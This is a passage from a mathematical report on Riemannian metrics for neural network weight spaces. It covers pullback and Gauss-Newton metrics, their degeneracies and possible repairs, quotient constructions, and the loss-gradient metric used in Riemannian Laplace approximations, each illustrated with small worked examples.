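Like the Hessian, $G$ is too large to store for most networks: with a million weights it would take up four terabytes in single precision. Most algorithms never need it. They need products $Gv$ for given vectors $v$, and Martens describes how to get them in three steps:

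1. Compute $Jv$ with a linearised forward pass, which carries the vector $v$ through the network layer by layer alongside the ordinary values (a Jacobian-vector product).
2. Multiply the result by $M$, one input at a time. For softmax this is $\pi \odot u - \pi(\pi^\top u)$, with $\odot$ for entrywise multiplication, so even the $C \times C$ matrix is unnecessary.
3. Multiply by $J^\top$ with a standard backward pass, the same operation that computes gradients in training.

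In the two-weight network at $(1, 2)$, take $v = (1, 0)$. The forward pass gives $Jv = (2, 4)$, the noise variance of 1 does not change it, and the backward pass returns $(2 \cdot 2 + 4 \cdot 4,\; 1 \cdot 2 + 2 \cdot 4) = (20, 10)$, the first column of $G$. This takes a similar amount of computation to ordinary backpropagation, and the results can be summed over batches of inputs. The conjugate gradient method solves linear systems using only products of $G$ with vectors, and the Lanczos method uses them to find leading eigenvalues and eigenvectors.

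When $NC < D$, exchanging the order of the factors gives a smaller matrix with the same non-zero eigenvalues. Write $M = L^\top L$ and let $A = LJ$, a matrix with $NC$ rows and $D$ columns. Then $G = A^\top A$ is $D \times D$, while $K = AA^\top$ is $NC \times NC$. If $A^\top A v = \lambda v$ with $\lambda \neq 0$ and $v \neq 0$, multiplying both sides by $A$ gives $AA^\top(Av) = \lambda(Av)$, and $Av$ cannot be zero because $\lambda v$ is not. The same argument works in the other direction. With a million weights and 1,000 examples of ten outputs each, $G$ has $10^{12}$ entries and $K$ has $10^8$. For unit Gaussian noise, $K = JJ^\top$ is the neural tangent kernel evaluated on the training inputs, and its entries describe how a small gradient step on one example changes the output at another.

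In the small network at $(1, 2)$ the kernel is $JJ^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 10 \\ 10 & 20 \end{pmatrix}$, with eigenvalues 25 and 0 as expected. (That it equals the metric at $(2, 1)$ is a coincidence.) In general the non-zero eigenvalue is $5(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$, which can differ between weights that compute the same function. At $(4, \tfrac{1}{2})$, which also computes $2x$, it is 81.25. The eigenvalues measure the metric relative to Euclidean length, which depends on the coordinates used for the weights.

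The small matrix helps with inversion too. By the Woodbury identity,

$$\left(\alpha I + A^\top A\right)^{-1} = \frac{1}{\alpha}\left[I - A^\top\left(\alpha I + AA^\top\right)^{-1}A\right],$$

so inverting the regularised metric only requires solving a system of size $NC$. Pehle and Slotine use this identity in an optimiser that gives every layer its own metric, a pullback plus a diagonal matrix. For a layer with $n$ weights and an output of size $d$, the cost falls from order $n^3$ to order $nd^2 + d^3$. Their construction ignores all interactions between layers, which is cheap but changes the geometry. In the two-weight network each weight is a layer of its own, so the pullback part becomes $\mathrm{diag}(20, 5)$. The direction $(1, -2)$, which leaves both outputs unchanged to first order, then has squared length 40 instead of 0. That may be acceptable in an optimiser, but for a posterior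 that should spread along such directions it discards the very information that matters.

### What the metric depends on

The pullback metric belongs to a network together with a set of inputs and a likelihood. The straight line $f(x) = \theta_1 x + \theta_2$ shows the role of the inputs. With unit noise and the single input $x = 1$, the matrix is $\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$, and the direction $(1, -1)$ has zero length. Adding the input $x = 3$ changes it to

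$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 3 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 4 \\ 4 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

under which $(1, -1)$ has length 2, the amount by which the output at $x = 3$ moves. Each further input can lengthen a direction or leave it as it was, but never shorten it. Some inputs contribute nothing: in the two-weight ReLU network with positive $w_2$, a negative $x$ gives zero output and a zero Jacobian. Two weight vectors that are close under a metric built from the training inputs may therefore disagree badly on other inputs.

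The likelihood sets the scale of $G$ and, in classification, the relative weight of the inputs. Cutting the noise variance from 1 to 0.01 multiplies $G$ by 100 and lengths measured with it by 10. This leaves the geodesics of $G$ unchanged, because a constant factor cancels in the Christoffel symbols, but it changes those of $G + \alpha I$ by shifting the balance between data and prior. A noise estimate that is wrong by a large factor therefore changes the shape of any posterior built on the regularised metric.

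### Geodesic distance and distance between outputs

The geodesic distance between two weight vectors can be larger than the distance between their outputs, although the two agree for infinitesimal steps. A path through weight space traces a path through output space, and it can only pass through outputs that the network can produce. If the straight line between two sets of outputs includes outputs that the network cannot produce, every available path is longer than that line.

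The model $f(\theta, x) = \cos(\theta - x)$, with one weight, unit Gaussian noise, and the inputs $0$ and $\pi/2$, has outputs $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, which lie on the unit circle. The Jacobian is $(-\sin\theta, \cos\theta)^\top$, so $G = \sin^2\theta + \cos^2\theta = 1$ everywhere, and geodesic distance is the difference in $\theta$. Between $\theta = 0$ and $\theta = \pi/2$ this distance is 1.57, the length of the arc, while the straight-line distance between the outputs is 1.41. Between $\theta = 0$ and $\theta = 2\pi$ it is 6.28, although the outputs are identical. In the two-weight ReLU network with positive $w_2$, the geodesic and straight-line distances are equal because the attainable outputs all lie on one straight line through the origin.

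For Gaussian noise of fixed variance, the square root of twice the KL divergence between two sets of predictions is their Euclidean (straight-line) distance divided by $\sigma$, which does not depend on any path between them. Martens describes the metric as only locally equivalent to the square root of the divergence. A method that penalises KL divergence and a method that follows geodesics will therefore treat nearby weights alike, but may treat distant ones differently.

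## When the construction is not a true metric: different weights, same outputs

### One-to-one maps and immersions

Yu and colleagues caution that the pullback may not be a true metric because the maps $h_n$ may not be one-to-one. The textbook they cite, Manfredo do Carmo's *Riemannian Geometry*, instead requires the map to be an immersion, meaning its derivative is one-to-one at every point. The stacked map $h$ is an immersion exactly when $J$ has rank $D$ everywhere, and $G$ is then a true metric if the output metric is positive definite.

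The pullback can be a true metric even when different weights give the same outputs. For example, the one-weight model with outputs $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ repeats every $2\pi$, but its metric equals 1 everywhere. Giving every weight a different output doesn't guarantee a true metric either. The model $f = \theta^3$ does this, but with unit noise its metric is $9\theta^4$, which is zero at $\theta = 0$.

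### Where zero-length directions come from

The hyperbolic tangent satisfies $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$, so flipping the signs of all the weights into and out of a tanh unit leaves the function unchanged. Yu and colleagues trained a network with one input, ten tanh units and one output on 150 of 200 points, holding out the rest. Sign flips and reorderings of the hidden units give a typical setting of its 31 weights about 3.7 billion equivalents ($2^{10} \times 10!$). These equivalents are isolated from one another, so they create no zero-length directions. The 150 outputs are enough for the Jacobian to reach rank 31.

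A smaller network makes this easy to check. Let $f(x) = a\tanh(wx)$, with inputs 1 and 2 and unit noise. At $(a, w) = (1, 1)$,

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.762 & 0.420 \\ 0.964 & 0.141 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \det G = (\det J)^2 \approx 0.088,$$

so the metric is positive definite. The weights $(-1, -1)$ compute the same function, but the geodesic distance between the two settings is 2.46. Any path between them has to pass through $a = 0$, where both outputs are zero, so the outputs must travel from $(0.762, 0.964)$ to the origin and back.

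Rescaling is different because it is continuous. For a hidden unit $a\,\sigma(w^\top x)$ with a positively homogeneous activation of degree $p$ (1 for ReLU), it replaces $(a, w)$ by $(c^{-p}a,\, cw)$. Differentiating with respect to $c$ at $c = 1$ gives the direction $(-pa,\, w)$. Dong and Cheng derive one such direction for every hidden unit. These directions have zero length at every input, so a network with $d$ inputs, $m$ hidden units, one output and no biases has $m(d+1)$ weights but a Jacobian of rank at most $md$, no matter how much data is used.

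More data can help if the network has fewer training outputs than weights ($D > NC$). Large networks do not always have this shortage. Roy and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 44,000 weights on MNIST, whose 60,000 training images supply 600,000 outputs. If that network's metric is degenerate, the reason is not too few outputs.

One reason may be that the softmax makes the output metric degenerate. A weight change has zero length if it adds the same number to all of an input's logits, even if that number differs between inputs. Suppose the final layer receives 84 hidden values and has a bias for each class. Adding the same 85 numbers to the weights and bias of every class changes the logits but no probability, so there are 85 zero-length directions whatever the data. Fixing one logit at zero prevents these shifts. If the last logit is fixed, the last row and column of $M$ are dropped,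 which for the probabilities $(0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$ leaves a positive-definite matrix with determinant 0.014.

Finally, the rank can drop at special weights. Consider two tanh units,

$$f(x) = a_1\tanh(w_1 x) + a_2\tanh(w_2 x),$$

with non-zero $a_1$ and $a_2$ and enough inputs for $J$ to have rank 4 at typical weights. Where $w_1 = w_2$, the units are copies of each other and the rank falls to 2. One of the new zero-length directions raises $a_1$ and lowers $a_2$ by the same amount, which leaves the function exactly as it was. Another raises $w_1$ in proportion to $a_2$ and lowers $w_2$ in proportion to $a_1$. Here the first-order changes cancel, but unless $a_1 + a_2 = 0$ a second-order change remains. In the two-weight ReLU network, a path could avoid such a change by curving along the set of weights with equal outputs. No curve can do so here, given enough distinct inputs. A zero-length direction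 at one point therefore does not guarantee a path along which the outputs stay constant.

A unit with $a = 0$ causes a similar drop, because its incoming weight has no effect. Sumio Watanabe built a statistical theory of such singular models, whose Fisher information is not invertible everywhere. For tanh networks with enough data, the singular weights form a thin set that a randomly chosen weight vector almost never falls in. A path can still cross this set, as the shortest path from $(1, 1)$ to $(-1, -1)$ does.

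### What fails without positive definiteness

A degenerate metric still assigns a length to every curve, and the distance between two points is still the greatest lower bound on the lengths of the curves joining them. But different points can be at distance zero, and several standard tools no longer work.

A degenerate $G$ has no inverse, so a Gaussian with precision matrix $G$ would need infinite variance along the null space. The Riemannian volume element $\sqrt{\det G}$ is also zero. If $G$ is degenerate everywhere, every region of weight space has zero volume, and no probability density can exist with respect to that volume. One of the point estimates that Yu and colleagues consider maximises the posterior density divided by $\sqrt{\det G}$, which here is zero.

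The Christoffel symbols contain $G^{-1}$ as well. To see what this does to geodesics, take Gaussian noise with unit variance and multiply the geodesic equation by $G = J^\top J$. The formula that Yu and colleagues use for the Christoffel symbols then gives, without the prior,

$$J^\top\left(J\ddot\gamma + \sum_{i,j=1}^{D} \dot\gamma_i\dot\gamma_j\,\frac{\partial^2 h}{\partial\theta_i\,\partial\theta_j}\right) = 0.$$

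The bracket is the second time derivative of the outputs, so the whole equation is

$$J^\top\,\frac{d^2}{dt^2}\,h(\gamma(t)) = 0.$$

Along a geodesic, the acceleration of the outputs is orthogonal to every first-order change in the outputs that a weight perturbation can produce. The consequences depend on the rank of $J$.

If the rank is $D$, the outputs move on a curved $D$-dimensional surface inside the output space and accelerate only as much as needed to stay on it. The equation determines $\ddot\gamma$ uniquely, so a starting point and a velocity determine the geodesic. The model with outputs on the unit circle is an example.

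If the rank is $NC$, the weights can produce every output change to first order, so the outputs must have zero acceleration and move in a straight line at constant speed. The equation puts $NC$ conditions on the $D$ components of $\ddot\gamma$, and when $D > NC$ it does not determine the rest of the weights' motion. For example, the network $w_1\mathrm{ReLU}(w_2x)$ with the single input $x = 1$ and positive weights has output $w_1w_2$. Suppose the weights start at $(1, 2)$ with velocity $(\tfrac12, 0)$, which raises the output at rate 1. One path that satisfies the equation keeps $w_2$ at 2 and reaches $(1.5, 2)$ after one unit of time. Another, with $w_1 = 1 + t/2 + t^2$ and $w_2 = (2+t)/w_1$, has the same start and initial velocity but reaches $(2.5, 1.2)$. Both endpoints give the output 3. The exponential map should return one point, but here it can return any positive weights with $w_1w_2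 = 3$.

The two difficulties occur together when the rank is below both $D$ and $NC$: the outputs move on a curved surface, and the weights that produce them are not unique. This happens in ReLU networks with plenty of data, because some of their weights can be rescaled without changing the outputs.

### Reparameterisation, coordinate change and "pseudo-Riemannian"

Papers in this field use "reparameterisation" for two different operations. Roy and colleagues use it to mean a move to different weights that compute the same outputs, such as $(w_1, w_2) \mapsto (2w_1, w_2/2)$. Yu and colleagues use it to mean a smooth, invertible relabelling of the whole parameter space, which this report calls a coordinate change.

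The two-weight ReLU network shows the difference. For positive weights, one can describe each weight vector by the product $s = w_1w_2$ and the ratio $r = w_1/w_2$ instead of $w_1$ and $w_2$. This is a coordinate change: each network gets new labels, and no network turns into another. With the single input $x = 1$ the output is $s$, so in the new coordinates the metric is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

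A coordinate change cannot alter the metric's rank, so the degeneracy remains, but it is now confined to $r$. The reparameterisation $(w_1, w_2) \mapsto (2w_1, w_2/2)$ keeps $s$ fixed and multiplies $r$ by 4.

A method can therefore be invariant in one sense and not in the other. An algorithm that gives equivalent results in the coordinates $(w_1, w_2)$ and $(s, r)$ might still treat the networks at $r = 1$ and $r = 4$ differently, although they compute the same function. When a paper calls its posterior "reparameterisation invariant", readers have to check which sense applies.

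"Pseudo-Riemannian" also has two meanings. In mathematics and physics, it describes a metric that may give some directions a negative squared length but whose matrix is always invertible. The metric of spacetime in special relativity is the standard example. Roy and colleagues use the word for a metric that is never negative but has a null space. The matrices

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

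illustrate the contrast. Under the matrix on the left, $(1, 1)$ has zero length, but its inner product with $(1, 0)$ is 1, and the matrix has an inverse. Christoffel symbols and geodesics work as usual. Under the matrix on the right, $(0, 1)$ has zero inner product with every vector, and no inverse exists. Textbook theorems about pseudo-Riemannian manifolds do not carry over to it. Bond, Özlü and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Induced Riemannian Metrics for Vision Transformer Feature Spaces*, who pull a metric back to the internal features of image-processing networks, use the clearer term "degenerate (singular) metric".

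### Merging equivalent weights

Different points at distance zero can be treated as the same point. Roy and colleagues call two weight vectors equivalent if a piecewise smooth path joins them along which the outputs on all the training inputs stay constant. Merging each class of equivalent weights into one point gives the quotient space. For the two-weight ReLU network with positive weights and a positive input, each class is a curve $w_1w_2 = s$, and the quotient space is the half-line of positive values of $s$. The tanh weights $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ remain separate points because no path of constant outputs joins them.

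If the outputs stay constant along a path, then $J\dot\gamma = 0$ and the path has length zero. Conversely, if a path has length zero and $M$ is positive definite, then $J\dot\gamma = 0$ at almost every time, and integrating over time shows that the outputs stay constant. Roy and colleagues conclude from this that two weight vectors are at distance zero exactly when they are equivalent.

For a softmax classifier, the conclusion holds if equivalence is defined by the predicted probabilities, but not if it is defined by the logits. For such a classifier $M$ is not positive definite, and adding the same number to all the output biases changes every logit while moving the weights by distance zero. The proof also assumes that two points at distance zero are joined by a path of length zero. In general there might only be a sequence of paths whose lengths shrink towards zero, but the further assumptions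 that Roy and colleagues introduce for their main theorem rule this out.

That theorem compares the pullback distance with a distance on the quotient space. To travel between two classes in the quotient space, one makes straight hops through weight space and pays their Euclidean length, while moves within a class are free. The quotient distance is the cheapest total, or the limit of ever cheaper ones. According to the theorem, each of the two distances becomes small whenever the other does, so they define the same topology. The proof requires two conditions:

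1. The singular values of $J$ lie between two positive constants $l$ and $L$ at every weight vector.
2. $J$ is Lipschitz, which means that it changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance the weights move.

These conditions imply much more than the theorem states. Take unit Gaussian noise, start at any weights $\theta_0$, choose any target outputs $y$, and let the weights move according to

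$$\dot\gamma = J^\top(JJ^\top)^{-1}\left(y - h(\theta_0)\right).$$

Multiplying by $J$ shows that the outputs move in a straight line from $h(\theta_0)$ to $y$ in one unit of time. The speed of the weights is at most $\lVert y - h(\theta_0)\rVert / l$, so they stay finite throughout. The network can therefore produce any set of training outputs. Moving every weight vector in this way until its outputs equal $y$ maps the whole weight space continuously onto the set of weights with outputs $y$, and leaves weights already in that set unchanged. Because weight space is connected, that set is connected too.

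Under these conditions, any two weight vectors with equal training outputs are equivalent. The pullback distance is the straight-line distance between outputs, and the quotient space is a copy of the whole output space. It follows that the pullback distance is at most $L$ times the quotient distance, and the quotient distance is at most $1/l$ times the pullback distance. The corresponding factors in the published proof are $3L$ and $6/l$.

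The tanh weights $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ give the same outputs but are 2.46 apart, so that network must violate the conditions. It does so at $a = w = 0$, where $J$ is zero. With two or more inputs, any ordinary feedforward network with a hidden layer also violates them when all its weights are zero. The hidden values are then the same for every input and have no influence on the outputs, so the rows of $J$ are identical for all inputs and its smallest singular value is zero. Roy and colleagues suggest restricting the weights to a ball of fixed radius to secure the upper bound $L$, but a ball around zero contains the point where the lower bound fails.

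Roy and colleagues support the lower bound by citing results on overparameterised networks at random initialisation and during training. Those results cover only weights near a typical training run, but the theorem assumes the bound at all weights. The bound also cannot hold when there are more outputs than weights ($NC > D$), as with 600,000 outputs and 44,000 weights. The version for general likelihoods replaces $JJ^\top$ with $M^{1/2}JJ^\top M^{1/2}$, so it fails for every softmax classifier that keeps all $C$ logits.

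A local result needs much weaker assumptions. If $J$ has rank $NC < D$ at one weight vector $\theta$, some $NC$ of its columns are independent, and by the inverse function theorem the training outputs can replace the corresponding $NC$ weights as coordinates near $\theta$. Varying the remaining weights with the outputs fixed traces out a smooth surface of dimension $D - NC$. Varying the outputs with the remaining weights fixed traces out a surface of dimension $NC$ on which no two nearby points give the same outputs. The surface of constant outputs is unique near $\theta$, but the other depends on which weights one holds fixed. In the two-weight ReLU network at $(1, 2)$, this second surface can be the horizontal line $w_2 = 2$ or the vertical line $w_1 = 1$, each of which crosses the curve $w_1w_2 = 2$ once.

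The rank can also be less than $NC$, as long as it is the same number $k$ throughout a neighbourhood. The weights there that give the same outputs then form a smooth surface of dimension $D - k$, and its tangent directions are exactly the null space. This covers ReLU networks with many inputs, away from special points such as those where two units coincide. At those points the rank drops, and the null space is larger than the set of directions in which the outputs can stay constant.

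### Invariances on all inputs and invariances on the data

Some weight directions that leave the training outputs unchanged to first order also leave the output unchanged at every other input, while others change it at new inputs. Both kinds appear when the small ReLU network is given a bias, $f(x) = w_1\mathrm{ReLU}(w_2x) + b$, and trained on the single input $x = 1$. At $(w_1, w_2, b) = (1, 2, 0)$ the Jacobian is $(2, 1, 1)$, and its null space contains both $(1, -2, 0)$ and $(0, 1, -1)$. At the new input $x = 3$ the Jacobian is $(6, 3, 1)$. The direction $(1, -2, 0)$ still has no first-order effect, because it comes from rescaling, but $(0, 1, -1)$ changes the output at rate 2. Adding $x = 3$ to the training data would remove $(0, 1, -1)$ from the null space and leave $(1, -2, 0)$ in it.

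Only data-dependent directions such as $(0, 1, -1)$ are informative about uncertainty. Moving along them produces networks that agree on the training data but disagree elsewhere, and posteriors built on the null space rely on this. Rescaling is uninformative because it leaves the network's outputs unchanged on every input.

Dong and Cheng take a quotient that removes only the freedom that holds for all inputs. They study networks with one hidden layer,

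$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i\,\sigma(w_i^\top x),$$

where $x$ has $d$ entries and $\sigma$ is positively homogeneous. They merge weight vectors that differ by a reordering of the hidden units or a rescaling of individual units. Their results apply to what they call regular weights, at which the rescaling directions are the only ones that leave the function unchanged to first order. This excludes units with $a_i = 0$ or $w_i = 0$ and pairs of units whose incoming weight vectors point the same way. If the symmetries also act properly on the regular set, a technical condition that keeps the quotient well behaved, the quotient is a smooth manifold. It has $md$ dimensions, since each of the $m$ units loses one to rescaling. On this manifold the map from weights to functions is an immersion, as do Carmo requires.

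The pullback metric from $N$ training inputs is a proper Riemannian metric on the quotient if its null space contains only the rescaling directions. The Jacobian $J$ must then have rank $md$, which requires at least $md$ training examples when the network has one output. A network with $m = 100$ hidden units and $d = 784$ input pixels would need 78,400 examples, more than MNIST has. With fewer examples, the null space also contains directions that depend on the data, and the metric on the quotient is degenerate.

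The two quotient theories can both apply only when $N = md$. The theorem of Roy and colleagues requires $J$ to have as many independent rows as there are training outputs, so $N$ can be at most $md$ for these networks, whereas Dong and Cheng require $N$ to be at least $md$.

Dong and Cheng acknowledge that their first proposition, on the null space at regular weights, follows immediately from the definition of regular. How much the theory covers therefore depends on how many weights are regular. For the quadratic activation $\sigma(z) = z^2$, one of their examples, no weights are regular if the network has two or more hidden units. The network depends on its weights only through the symmetric matrix $Q = \sum_i a_i w_iw_i^\top$. Changing $w_1$ by a small multiple of $a_2w_2$, and $w_2$ by the same multiple of $-a_1w_1$, leaves $Q$ unchanged to first order, yet this change neither reorders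 nor rescales the units. One has to merge all weights with the same $Q$ instead, which is easy here because $Q$ is known explicitly.

Dong and Cheng also describe the weights that are not regular, for piecewise-polynomial activations such as ReLU and again assuming that the symmetries act properly. In this case, weight space splits into finitely many smooth pieces, and the rank of $J$ is constant on each. The number of zero-length directions can change when a path crosses from one piece to another.

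### Four possible repairs

The simplest repair is the regularised pullback metric $G + \alpha I$. All its eigenvalues are at least $\alpha$, so the inverse, the volume and the Christoffel symbols exist and geodesics are unique. Yu and colleagues justify the added term statistically, as the curvature of the negative log-prior. Bond and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity to their feature-space metric to make it invertible.

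The drawback of adding $\alpha I$ to $G$ is that equivalent weights are no longer at distance zero. With $\alpha = 1$ and any positive inputs, the distance from the ReLU weights $(1, 2)$ to $(2, 1)$ lies between 1.41, their Euclidean distance, and 1.44, the Euclidean length of the curve $w_1w_2 = 2$ connecting them. Reducing $\alpha$ brings them closer together but makes $G + \alpha I$ harder to invert accurately. If the largest eigenvalue of $G$ is 25 and $\alpha = 0.01$, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue of $G + \alpha I$ to the smallest is about 2,500.

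It is debatable whether a posterior should place equivalent weights at distance zero. Roy and colleagues argue that the true posterior assigns the same density to all weights that compute the same function, but the Gaussian prior that they and most others use can give such weights different densities. The ReLU weights $(1, 2)$ and $(4, \tfrac12)$, for example, compute the same function, but their squared norms are 5 and 16.25. With $\alpha = 1$, the prior density is about 280 times higher at $(1, 2)$. The likelihoods are equal, so the exact posterior density is higher by the same factor. A posterior that treated the two alike would be closer to Roy and colleagues' ideal but further from the exact posterior under this prior.

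A pseudo-inverse inverts the non-zero eigenvalues of $G$ and replaces the inverse of each zero eigenvalue with zero. In the geodesic equation, this selects the acceleration with the smallest Euclidean norm among those that satisfy the equation. If $J$ has rank $NC$, the result is sensible, because a path whose initial velocity lies in the null space keeps the outputs constant. From $(1, 2)$ with velocity $(1, -2)$, the path bends along $w_1w_2 = 2$ instead of running straight to $(2, 0)$, where the output is zero. But which acceleration is smallest depends on the coordinates, and the pseudo-inverse jumps where the rank changes. In the same network with one input $x = 1$, the non-zero eigenvalue is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$. At $(0, 0.001)$ its inverse is a million, while at the origin the pseudo-inverse is zero. A computation with rounding errors needs a threshold below which an eigenvalue counts as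 zero, and the choice of threshold can change the result enormously.

Projection splits each small step into a part inside the null space and a part orthogonal to it, and keeps only one of them. The orthogonal part changes the training outputs, while the null-space part preserves them to first order, provided one recomputes the null space as the weights move. The split depends on the coordinates because it uses Euclidean orthogonality. Dong and Cheng treat it as a convenient choice and show that their metric on the quotient does not depend on it. Steps orthogonal to the null space do not generally stay on one surface. If the null space turns from point to point, a series of such steps can return the training outputs to their starting values but end at different weights.

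The quotient avoids these arbitrary choices, but it is rarely practical. It requires coordinates for the classes, such as $s = w_1w_2$ or the matrix $Q$, and nobody has usable coordinates for deep networks in general. Turning a posterior over weights into one over classes would also require integrating over each class. Roy and colleagues call this impractical and know of no work that attempts it.

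Merging weights that give the same training outputs would also discard information needed for Bayesian prediction. If the straight line $\theta_1x + \theta_2$ is observed only at $x = 1$, all weights with the same $\theta_1 + \theta_2$ are merged, even though their lines pass through every possible value at $x = 3$. Merging only weights that agree on all inputs keeps these lines distinct, but the pullback metric from the single observation still gives zero length to the direction $(1, -1)$.

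## The first Riemannian Laplace approximation for networks, built on the loss gradient (2023)

In 2023, Bergamin and colleagues at the Technical University of Denmark presented a method at NeurIPS that keeps the Gaussian from the ordinary Laplace approximation but moves each sample along a geodesic instead of a straight line. Their metric comes from the training loss instead of the network's outputs, so it avoids the rank problems of the pullback metric.

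### From a Gaussian velocity to a weight vector

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the network to obtain the MAP estimate $\theta_*$.
2. Compute the covariance $\Sigma$ of the ordinary Laplace approximation there.
3. Draw a velocity $v$ from $\mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma)$.
4. Follow the geodesic that leaves $\theta_*$ with velocity $v$ for one unit of time, and keep the endpoint $\mathrm{Exp}_{\theta_*}(v)$.

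One repeats the last two steps for each sample, runs the network with each endpoint as its weights, and averages the predictions. Each Riemannian sample has an ordinary counterpart, $\theta_* + v$, with the same velocity $v$, and the metric affects only the Riemannian sample's endpoint.

The covariance comes from a Taylor expansion of the loss as a function of the velocity:

$$\mathcal{L}\left(\mathrm{Exp}_{\theta_*}(v)\right) \approx \mathcal{L}(\theta_*) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,v^\top \nabla^2\mathcal{L}(\theta_*)\,v.$$

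The geodesic's bending does not affect the expansion to second order in the velocity $v$, because its first contribution is multiplied by the gradient, which is zero at $\theta_*$. The velocities therefore have the same Gaussian distribution as the steps in the ordinary Laplace approximation. But the exponential map, which turns velocities into weights, is not linear, so the resulting distribution over weights need not be Gaussian.

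Bergamin and colleagues illustrate the effect with logistic regression on two classes that a straight line can separate. One ordinary Laplace sample lands where the true posterior is nearly zero and classifies badly. The geodesic that starts with the same velocity ends in the tail of the true posterior, at weights that classify well.

### A metric from the slope of the loss

The gradient metric is

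$$G_{\nabla}(\theta) = I + \nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)^\top.$$

It is also a pullback, but through the map $g(\theta) = (\theta, \mathcal{L}(\theta))$, which pairs each weight vector with its loss. The image of $g$ is the graph of the loss, a $D$-dimensional surface in a space of $D+1$ dimensions. With the Euclidean metric on that larger space,

$$J_g = \begin{pmatrix} I \\ \nabla\mathcal{L}^\top \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_g^\top J_g = I + \nabla\mathcal{L}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}^\top.$$

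The squared length of a small step $v$ is $\lVert v\rVert^2 + (\nabla\mathcal{L}^\top v)^2$. The first term is the squared distance moved in weight space, and the second is, to first order, the squared change in the loss.

Since $g(\theta)$ contains $\theta$, $g$ maps different weights to different points. Its Jacobian $J_g$ contains an identity block and so has rank $D$ everywhere, which makes $g$ an immersion. The metric is therefore positive definite for any network with a smooth loss, no matter how little data there is. Its eigenvalue is $1 + \lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}\rVert^2$ along the gradient and 1 in every direction orthogonal to it.

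This metric measures changes in loss, which can differ greatly from changes in output. Take the network $w_1\mathrm{ReLU}(w_2x)$ at the weights $(1, 2)$, with inputs 1 and 2 and unit noise, and leave out the prior. The output-based metric has eigenvalues 25 and 0 whatever the targets are. If the targets are 2 and 4, the fit is perfect, the gradient is zero and the gradient metric is the identity. If they are 1 and 3, the gradient is $(6, 3)$ and

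$$G_{\nabla}(1, 2) = \begin{pmatrix} 37 & 18 \\ 18 & 10 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 46 and 1. Neither the network nor its outputs have changed.

At an exact MAP estimate, the gradient metric is the identity, so only $\Sigma$ contains information about which weights matter. Away from the MAP estimate, the metric lengthens only the gradient direction, while an output-based metric can lengthen as many directions as the rank of the Jacobian.

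### The geodesic equation

For a map into a Euclidean space, geodesics satisfy the condition derived earlier for Gaussian outputs: the acceleration of the image is orthogonal to the surface. Applied to $g$, this gives

$$J_g^\top\,\frac{d^2}{dt^2}\,g(\gamma(t)) = \ddot\gamma + \nabla\mathcal{L}\,\frac{d^2\mathcal{L}}{dt^2} = 0.$$

By the chain rule, $d^2\mathcal{L}/dt^2 = \dot\gamma^\top\nabla^2\mathcal{L}\,\dot\gamma + \nabla\mathcal{L}^\top\ddot\gamma$. Substituting $\ddot\gamma = -\nabla\mathcal{L}\,d^2\mathcal{L}/dt^2$ and solving gives

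$$\frac{d^2\mathcal{L}}{dt^2} = \frac{\dot\gamma^\top\nabla^2\mathcal{L}\,\dot\gamma}{1 + \lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}\rVert^2}, \qquad \ddot\gamma = -\,\frac{\nabla\mathcal{L}}{1 + \lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}\rVert^2}\;\dot\gamma^\top\nabla^2\mathcal{L}\,\dot\gamma.$$

Bergamin and colleagues reach the second equation from the general formula, by inverting $G_{\nabla}$ with the Sherman–Morrison identity.

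The weights accelerate only along the loss gradient. The acceleration points downhill where the loss curves upwards along the path, and it is zero where the loss has no curvature along the path.

Each evaluation of the right-hand side takes one gradient and one Hessian-vector product, $\nabla^2\mathcal{L}\,\dot\gamma$, whose inner product with $\dot\gamma$ gives the required scalar $\dot\gamma^\top\nabla^2\mathcal{L}\,\dot\gamma$. Automatic differentiation computes the Hessian-vector product without forming the Hessian, and no $D \times D$ matrix needs to be stored or inverted. A full solver step takes several evaluations.

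The metric also limits how much the loss can rise. Speed is constant along a geodesic, and at an exact minimum the initial speed is the Euclidean length of $v$, so

$$\lVert\dot\gamma\rVert^2 + \left(\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dt}\right)^2 = \lVert v\rVert^2.$$

The loss therefore rises at a rate of at most $\lVert v\rVert$, and the endpoint's loss exceeds the minimum by at most $\lVert v\rVert$. The increase in loss along a straight step has no such limit. In a network with 1,800 weights and prior precision 1, the Gauss–Newton covariance gives velocities a typical length of at most about 42. A velocity of that length raises the total loss by at most about 42, which is less than 0.01 per example with 5,000 training examples.

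The difference can be large in a ring-shaped valley. Suppose the loss over two weights is $500(r-1)^2$, where $r$ is the distance from the origin. A straight step from $(1, 0)$ with velocity $(0, 1.57)$ ends at $(1, 1.57)$, where the loss is about 370. The geodesic with the same starting point and velocity turns through about 88 degrees and ends at a radius of 1.02, with a loss below 0.25. However, distance spent climbing the loss surface shortens the move in weight space, and Yu and colleagues later proved that the resulting samples lie too close to the MAP estimate even when the posterior is exactly Gaussian.

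### Earlier work on spheres and Markov chains

Both the recipe and the metric had precursors. Søren Hauberg, one of the method's four authors, had studied Laplace approximations on a sphere as part of a method for tracking directions over time. Hauberg (2018), in *Directional Statistics with the Spherical Normal Distribution*, gives the spherical analogue of a Gaussian the density

$$p(x) \propto \exp\left(-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert\mathrm{Log}_\mu(x)\rVert^2\right),$$

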